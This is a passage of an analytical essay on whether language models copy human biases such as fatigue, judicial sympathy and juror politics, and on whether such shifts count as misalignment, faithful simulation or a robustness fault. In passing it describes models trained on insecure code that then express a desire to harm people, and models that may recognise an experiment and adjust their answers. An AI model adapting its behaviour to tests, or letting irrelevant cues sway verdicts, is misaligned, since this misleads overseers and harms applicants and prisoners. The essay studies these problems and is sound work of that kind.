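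The biases themselves were often several times too large. An h of 0.46 is like a rise from 50% to 72% in the share choosing an option, while 2.78 is like a rise from about 1% to 99%. Pilli and Nallur set the models to vary their output as little as possible, so a slight preference could again have become a near-unanimous choice.

It is harder to tell whether the models captured the effect of strain, because the human effect is uncertain. Pilli and Nallur report that the hard conversation significantly strengthened the bias in the rescue and bus-or-car choices. But their confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for groups of about 44 people. With the usual formula, the two increases have p values of roughly 0.08 and 0.26, so either could be due to chance.

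The researchers correlated the changes in people's bias across the six choices with the changes in each model's. GPT-4.1 came closest to people, at 0.77 (p = 0.07), but only when prompted to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and avoid overthinking. GPT-5 scored −0.77 with the plainest prompt, meaning its biases tended to change in the opposite direction to people's. The researchers tested seven models with three prompts each. A correlation based on six points will be at least this strong, in either direction, about 10% of the time by chance, so two such results out of 21 are about what chance would produce.

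Telling GPT-4.1 to be biased also created biases that people did not have. In the investment choice, where the human effect was 0.08 after a simple conversation, the model's rose to 2.77. A prompt telling a model it was exhausted might do the same. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that a model may also recognise an experiment, infer what it is meant to show and adapt its answers. Experimenters usually hide that purpose from participants. Pilli and Nallur adapted their choices from published experiments, some of them decades old and widely discussed, so a model could easily recognise them.

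### A bias that judges don't write down

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the main model, GPT-4o, did not reproduce a human bias at all. Posner and Saran gave it an appeal that Spamann (the legal scholar who reanalysed the asylum data) and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A military officer had been convicted of aiding war crimes, and the judges had to uphold or reverse the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the officer was sympathetic (had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation) or unsympathetic (had mocked the court), and whether the precedent, an earlier decision by the same court, favoured upholding or reversing the conviction.

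Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often the judges and the model upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Officer | Precedent favours | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 72% |

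Overall, the judges upheld the sympathetic officer's conviction in 9 of 16 cases and the unsympathetic officer's in 14 of 15. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. Law students in a later version of the experiment behaved much like GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge:

- **Predicting.** They asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. The model answered 18 in three versions and 17 in the other, so it predicted almost no effect of either sympathy or precedent.
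- **Weighing sympathy.** They told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take this into account. It mentioned the officer's good deeds, then dismissed them. Its decisions came slightly closer to the judges', but only because it stopped following the precedent.
- **Adopting a philosophy.** They told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges respond to more than the law. In the version with a sympathetic officer and a precedent for conviction, it still upheld the conviction every time, and used moral and policy arguments to defend the legal rule.
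- **Changing the role.** They asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Sympathy now had a significant effect, which Posner and Saran describe as bringing the model closer to the judges. But by their own account, it agreed *more* often with the conviction of the sympathetic officer, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

Their explanation is that models learn the official account of judging, in which judges apply rules, because most legal writing describes it that way. The judges' written reasons fit this account. None mentioned sympathy, even though it seems to have affected their decisions. A model would therefore not learn this bias from judges' descriptions of how they decide. It could still learn the bias from how the facts of cases relate to their outcomes, but judges write up the facts after deciding and may leave out whatever doesn't support the result.

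Newer models gave mixed results. Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect, as did GPT-4.1 at one randomness setting, where its decisions differed from the judges' by only 7 points on average. At a slightly lower setting, GPT-4.1 showed no sympathy effect and tended to go against the precedent. Gemini 3 Pro also showed no sympathy effect and differed from the judges by about 60 points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

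Summarizing the longest documents probably did not cause GPT-4o to miss the sympathy cues, though Posner and Saran suggest it did. Those documents were the trial judgment and the precedent. The details about the officer's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which the model received in full.

The human result is uncertain too. It comes from 31 judges and one case, and the 95% interval for the effect of sympathy runs from 8 to 61 percentage points. The judges also upheld the sympathetic officer's conviction more often when the precedent was against it, which makes little sense under any theory and may well be chance. The human effect that GPT-4o did not reproduce might therefore be much smaller than the one in the table.

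### Jurors with a political profile

Simulated jurors show much stronger biases, perhaps because the experimenter wrote the biases into their descriptions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each juror had a short biography and a political score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal), and each defendant had a score showing which side would sympathize more. Multiplying the two scores measures how well juror and defendant match. For example, a defendant at +4 scores 12 with a liberal juror at +3 and −12 with a conservative juror at −3.

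Conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than liberal jurors. In most models, a better match also made the juror more lenient after hearing the defendant's statement, and no model showed a significant opposite effect. Wu points out that both patterns resemble findings from research on human juries.

However, the design made these patterns likely. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, defendants and jurors, and scored the defendants for sympathy. It was instructed to include defendants who fit common stereotypes. Human experts checked the materials, but each simulated juror's verdict prompt included the line "Your role background may affect your decision." A model that followed this prompt would show a bias whether or not real jurors have one of that size.

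Wu also asked 12 Americans to judge 25 of the cases, but nearly all placed themselves near the political centre, so Wu could not tell from their answers whether real jurors favour defendants like themselves. Wu adds that people easily overlook a defendant's background in a written survey. If so, the models were reacting to a detail that people reading the same text tend to miss.

The defendant's statement made the verdicts of the 12 people in the human group harsher by 0.29 on average, on a severity scale from 0 to 15, often because they took remorse as a sign of guilt. Sixteen of the 20 models also became harsher, and the other four became more lenient. Twelve models became harsher by more than people did, including GPT-5.5 (0.65) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.87). Twelve people are too few to give a precise human figure, but the models differed so much from one another that they can't all be faithful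 simulations of the same jurors.

### Simulating a tired reviewer

Suppose the bank wants to know how its own reviewers decide at the end of a double shift, and asks a model instead of testing them. If the bank only adds a late timestamp to the files, the model may miss a real effect, because tired reviewers, like the judges, may not write down what influenced them. If the bank tells the model to act exhausted, it may get a large effect even if tired reviewers decide almost normally. Without human data, the bank would see nothing wrong with either result.

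After the simple conversations in Pilli and Nallur's experiment, GPT-4.1's biases ranged from 1.8 to 9.8 times the human ones. Some of that spread comes from imprecise human estimates, but the results don't support correcting for exaggeration by dividing every simulated effect by the same number. The bank would have to test real reviewers, rested and tired, on some of the same files to find out how far the model was off. The simulation would save the bank work only if the same correction also held for files the reviewers had not seen.

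## Misalignment or faithful simulation

If the bank's model turned down more applicants when their files had a timestamp late in the day, people would disagree about whether that was a failure.

On the *simulator view*, the model is imitating people who write at that hour, as it was trained to do. On the *misalignment view*, the model is slightly misaligned because it has failed to do what its user wanted, and an AI system is aligned, in the usual sense, if it does what its developers and users intend. On the *robustness view*, a meaningless detail has made the answer worse, and referring to aims or characters does not help explain why.

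### The tired character

Prediction training rewards realistic text, whether or not it is true. If a transcript shows an exhausted student getting one sum after another wrong, the next answer is probably wrong too, and a model that gave the right one would be predicting badly. Likewise, the chess model that blundered more when the clock ran low was doing what it was trained to do. More capable models can still show this effect, because they are also better at predicting poor work. Supporters of the simulator view therefore distinguish the model from the characters in its text, much as we distinguish a novelist from a foolish narrator.

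This argument applies most directly to base models, but banks use assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, in pretraining, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas.

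Part of Marks and colleagues' evidence is that assistants describe themselves as human, which developers had no obvious reason to train them to do. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business offered to deliver a customer's order in person, in a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. If an assistant can pick up human panic and the mistakes that go with it, it could presumably pick up tiredness too.

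Lu and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in a model's activations that separated the Assistant from other characters. The direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could push the activations away from the Assistant's end, and the models then behaved less like assistants.

The persona account explains well how a tired clerk's habits could get into an assistant's answers, but it doesn't excuse them. The Assistant is a helpful, knowledgeable character who doesn't get tired. If the model gets stricter at 1 a.m., it is either simulating the wrong person or simulating the Assistant badly. So even someone who fully accepts the persona account can call the late-night verdict a mistake. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

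### What the user meant

The misalignment view judges a model by what people wanted it to do, and nobody who asks for a parole recommendation wants it to depend on whether it is made before or after lunch. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first. Another is care, which includes doing work people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A recommendation that changes with the time of day is neither faithful to what the person wanted nor reliable.

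The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applied the word "misaligned" even to some mistakes made without a bad motive. The word may still seem too strong, since it usually suggests a system with goals of its own, but the spec's category of "misaligned goals" included misunderstanding the task, as when a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. The spec put a wrong drug dose under "execution errors", a separate category for cases where the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly.

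The tired verdict could be either misalignment or an execution error. If the model is continuing the loan file as a weary reviewer would, it is doing the wrong task, and "misaligned" fits. If it is assessing the applicant and the timestamp skews the result, it has made an execution error. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the October 2026 version has a single category for failures that originate with the model, which the earlier version separated. Mowshowitz would have kept the distinction, and the loan example supports him because the two causes call for different remedies.

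### A fault with no goal behind it

The date experiments are the best evidence for the robustness view because the flips they produced had little overall direction. Neither a goal nor the simulation of a tired character easily explains why a model would find the zeros of x² + 1 on 12 February and miss them on 10 February.

The persona account also allows for this sort of error. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, not known any better, or used the number for some other purpose, such as a coded message. When an assistant miscounts the R's in "strawberry", they think it is probably because the underlying model lacks the correct answer, like the author who didn't know any better. A late-night refusal could reflect the same kind of limitation, or it could be like a deliberate mistake by the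 author.

Adding a line to the loan file saying that the reviewer works nights and started at midnight could help tell these explanations apart. A 1 a.m. stamp would then suggest a fresh reviewer, and a 10 a.m. stamp would suggest one who has been working for ten hours. If the model is simulating the reviewer, the effect of the stamp should shrink or reverse. If it is only reacting to the text "1 a.m.", the extra line should make little difference.

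The three views can all be true of the same shift. It could come from imitating tired reviewers, defeat the user's purpose, and be reduced by the same training as any other robustness fault. Whether it is a failure depends on what the model was supposed to do.

### Two standards

An assistant should give the same verdict when only an irrelevant cue changes:

f(case, cue) = f(case, other cue)

Here f is the model's verdict. If the model samples its answers at random, the equation applies to the probability of each verdict. This is the invariance that the bank wanted from the start, and it is not enough by itself, because a model that refuses everybody satisfies it. Zheng and colleagues add a second requirement for tasks with an explicit rule, such as choosing the cheapest product that meets a list of requirements. The rule determines the right answer from the task information alone:

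right answer = g(task information)

Adding text that doesn't change the task information doesn't change the right answer either, so Zheng and colleagues can count a move away from that answer as an error. Many close loan decisions have no rule that determines the right answer, so an experimenter can only check whether the decision stays the same when such text is added.

A simulation has to match people:

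P_model(answer | case, cue) = P_human(answer | case, cue)

This covers the whole spread of answers, not just the most common one.

If a cue has no effect on people, the human probabilities are the same with either cue, so a perfectly faithful simulation is also invariant. An invariant model can still be wrong about people. If the cue does affect people, no model can be both invariant and perfectly faithful on the same prompts. An invariant model has one approval rate for both cues, so its best simulation is the midpoint of the two human rates, which is off from each by half the difference between them.

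- If tiredness alone really took parole approvals from 65% to 5%, the invariant model would miss by 30 points.
- If tiredness has an effect of d = 0.10, which would take approvals from 65% to 61%, it would miss by 2 points.

The second figure is much more consistent with the better-controlled studies of fatigue. So for tiredness, the choice of standard may matter less than the argument about it implies. A model that ignored the time of day could simulate tired professionals decently, and quite possibly better than a model told to act exhausted.

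### A parole file, a novel and a survey

Suppose a parole board asks a model for a recommendation on a file stamped 11:50 a.m., just before lunch. The board wants an assessment of the prisoner, so the invariance standard applies, and the recommendation should be the same as if the file were stamped 9:10. Even if human judges are harsher before lunch, that wouldn't justify a harsher recommendation from the model. People often cite the hungry judges as a reason to bring software into the courts, and software that copied them would have the same flaw it was meant to avoid.

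Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a doctor, twenty hours into a shift, misreads a chart. Here the user wants the error. Neither equation quite fits, because the doctor's mistakes need to suit the plot and don't have to match the error rates of real doctors. Similarly, under the 2025 Spec, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the default against swearing.

But the novelist might then step outside the story and ask what the correct dose would have been. The model's answer should be correct and unaffected by the doctor's exhaustion. This would be a hard test, because the scene with the tired doctor is still in the prompt.

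Finally, suppose a researcher asks a model to simulate 1,000 people rating their lives on a rainy day. Under the simulation standard, the rain should lower the ratings only as much as it lowers real people's, which is probably very little, so a model that gave much lower ratings would fail. If the researcher then asks the same model to calculate the average rating, the rain should not affect the arithmetic.

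The novelist and the researcher both need the model to switch standards in the middle of a conversation. It would serve them badly if it never let cues such as time of day or mood affect its output, or if it never left character.

### How the parole curve could fail both standards

A model could be given the same parole file several times, with only the file's place in the day's list changed. If the model's chance of recommending release fell from 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, as in the famous graph of judges' rulings, it would fail the invariance standard. It would also fail as a faithful simulation of judges if, as critics argue, the graph is an artefact of which cases were heard when.

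The simulation standard holds the case fixed, whereas the graph averages over different cases at each position:

P(parole | position) = sum over cases of P(case | position) × P(parole | case, position)

The average approval rate can fall because judges treat the same case more harshly later on, or because weaker cases come later. Suppose judges grant 90% of strong requests and 10% of weak ones at any hour, and strong requests make up 70% of those heard first and 20% of those heard last. The approval rate would then fall from 66% to 26% without the judges becoming harsher.

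- Start of session: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%
- End of session: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Approvals fall by 40 percentage points, although no judge would have decided any case differently at another time. If a model subtracted those 40 points from a strong request because it came last, it would give the prisoner a 50% chance of approval, but the real judges would give 90%.

Some of the decline may be a real effect of when a case is heard, and a faithful simulation should include that part, but in the newer parole data it is far below 60 points. The steep curve would be correct only for a different request, such as a simulation of a whole day in court, including who came before the judges and in what order. In that simulation, the approval rate should fall as it did in the records, whatever the cause.

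A model that learned the steep curve probably got it from retellings of the study. Calling a model a simulator is ambiguous, because prediction training makes it match its training text, which may not match how people behave. A model that denies prisoners parole before lunch may therefore reproduce what people write about judges while badly misrepresenting how judges decide. We would need data on people's decisions to defend its answers as an accurate simulation of people.

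### Relevant dates and unstated roles

One objection to the invariance standard is that dates and times sometimes matter. A prisoner may become eligible for parole on a certain day, and a payslip may be too old to prove an applicant's income. OpenAI told its models in 2025 to consider the time between messages when judging whether a user had changed the subject. A model trained to ignore every date and hour would get these cases wrong, so somebody has to decide which cues are irrelevant to which tasks.

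The same cue can also matter for one part of an answer and not for another. A clerk who mentions being exhausted might appreciate a shorter explanation, but the applicant should get the same decision. The October 2026 Spec has a new subsection on considering context carefully, which gives roughly the right rule for this case. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request.

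A harder problem is that users rarely say which role they want. "How would a judge rule on this at 11:50?" could be a request for a prediction or an indirect request for advice. A file with no instructions looks like text to continue.

Developers have at least chosen a default. The 2025 Spec says the model is designed to play only one participant in a conversation, the assistant. Mowshowitz reports that under the 2026 version, the model should try to cover the possible readings of an ambiguous question and ask for clarification where needed. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

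Invariance is also the safer default for judgements, because wrongly simulating a person can do far more harm than wrongly giving a steady assessment. If a parole board wants an assessment and the model simulates a hungry judge, a prisoner may stay in prison as a result, whereas a researcher who wanted simulated judges and got steady assessments loses some realism and can ask again.

### The same tilt in a million decisions

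Even a very small bias can cause many errors when it affects enough decisions. The late stamp in the invented loan example added only 0.6 of a percentage point to the error rate, but over a million files that would mean 6,000 more errors.

People make errors too, but theirs partly cancel, because one reviewer is strict and another is lenient. A model applies the same tilt every time. The argument is easier to assess if we split the average error of a group of reviewers into two parts:

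average error = shared tilt + average of the individual leanings

The second part shrinks as the group grows. Among US asylum judges, the gap between the fairly strict and the fairly lenient was more than 20 percentage points. On a bell curve, a 20-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. The average leaning of 100 randomly picked judges would then have a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √100 = 1.5 points. The shared tilt doesn't shrink, because if every judge is 2 points harsher when tired, the average of 100 tired judges is also 2 points harsher.

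If people share a tiredness bias, it would not average out across them, and a model that copied it exactly would do no more harm on average than they do. Even when judges' biases do average out, an asylum seeker assigned to a strict judge is still worse off. A model with a small constant bias might treat people more equally than a hundred judges whose biases average out.

However, a shared model takes away the chance of a second opinion. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three refuse the same good applicant only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they all use the same model with the same prompt and settings, that figure could be as high as 10%, in which case any good applicant refused by one bank would also be refused by the other two.

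Using different models might restore some independence, depending on the cue. In the year-long date tests, a date that lowered one model's accuracy was hardly more likely than chance to lower another's, so their date errors would mostly be independent. But all eight models tested by Zheng and colleagues responded in the same direction to accounts of other people's failures and successes. Each chose the less cautious option less than 40% of the time after reading about failures and more than 58% of the time after reading about successes. Three banks using three different models could therefore all become more cautious after the models read the same bad news.

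### Training and testing

If the problem is robustness, developers can train for invariance directly, a method known as *consistency training*. They give the model a case without the cue and record its answer. They then add an irrelevant cue, such as a late timestamp, and train the model to give the recorded answer anyway. The aim is to shrink the difference between

P_model(answer | case) and P_model(answer | case, cue)

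over many cases and cues. Nobody has to know the right answers, which is convenient for close calls. The drawback is that if the original answer was wrong, the model learns to be wrong consistently. The training data should also include additions that ought to change the answer, such as an expired deadline, or the model may learn to disregard anything added to a file. And training on timestamps might do nothing for moods, so developers would have to test on kinds of cue that they left out of the training.

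Simpler remedies have worked only partly. Zheng and colleagues had models read real Reddit opinions before choosing between, for example, remote and office work. A reminder to stay objective narrowed the gap between the effects of opposing opinions by 15% to 20%. In another test, they presented the accounts of failure and success as a software tool's output instead of a user's message. Four of five models still became more cautious after failures and less cautious after successes, while the fifth, Mistral, became less cautious after failures.

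Developers already train models to give some instructions priority over others. Zheng and colleagues point out that this doesn't address the problem, because the extra text doesn't have to contain an instruction for the model to reject. A timestamp also contains no such instruction.

The simulator view suggests making the role explicit, in training as well as in use. Marks and colleagues discuss supporting evidence from models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In unrelated conversations, these models expressed a desire to harm people, but this didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code nobody asked for suggests a malicious or careless character, while writing it on request suggests a cooperative one. They compare training on requested insecure code to praising a child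 for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

The same reasoning should apply to tired people's mistakes. A developer who wants a model to portray exhausted doctors convincingly could train it on their errors, as long as the training prompts ask for an exhausted doctor. Without such prompts, the Assistant might become careless. This extrapolates from training on insecure code, and a developer would need to check that the model makes these errors only when playing the role.

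Anyone who considers the bias misalignment would naturally test whether a model behaves as its developer intended. OpenAI reports Model Spec compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. An overall rate could easily miss a timestamp bias, because rejecting a borderline applicant looks reasonable at any hour. A tester can detect the bias only by submitting the same files with both timestamps and comparing the decisions.

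The bank could run that comparison twice, once asking the model to make loan decisions and once asking it to predict what the bank's reviewers would decide. The timestamp should make no difference to the model's decisions, but it should shift its predictions by as much as the hour shifts the real reviewers' decisions.
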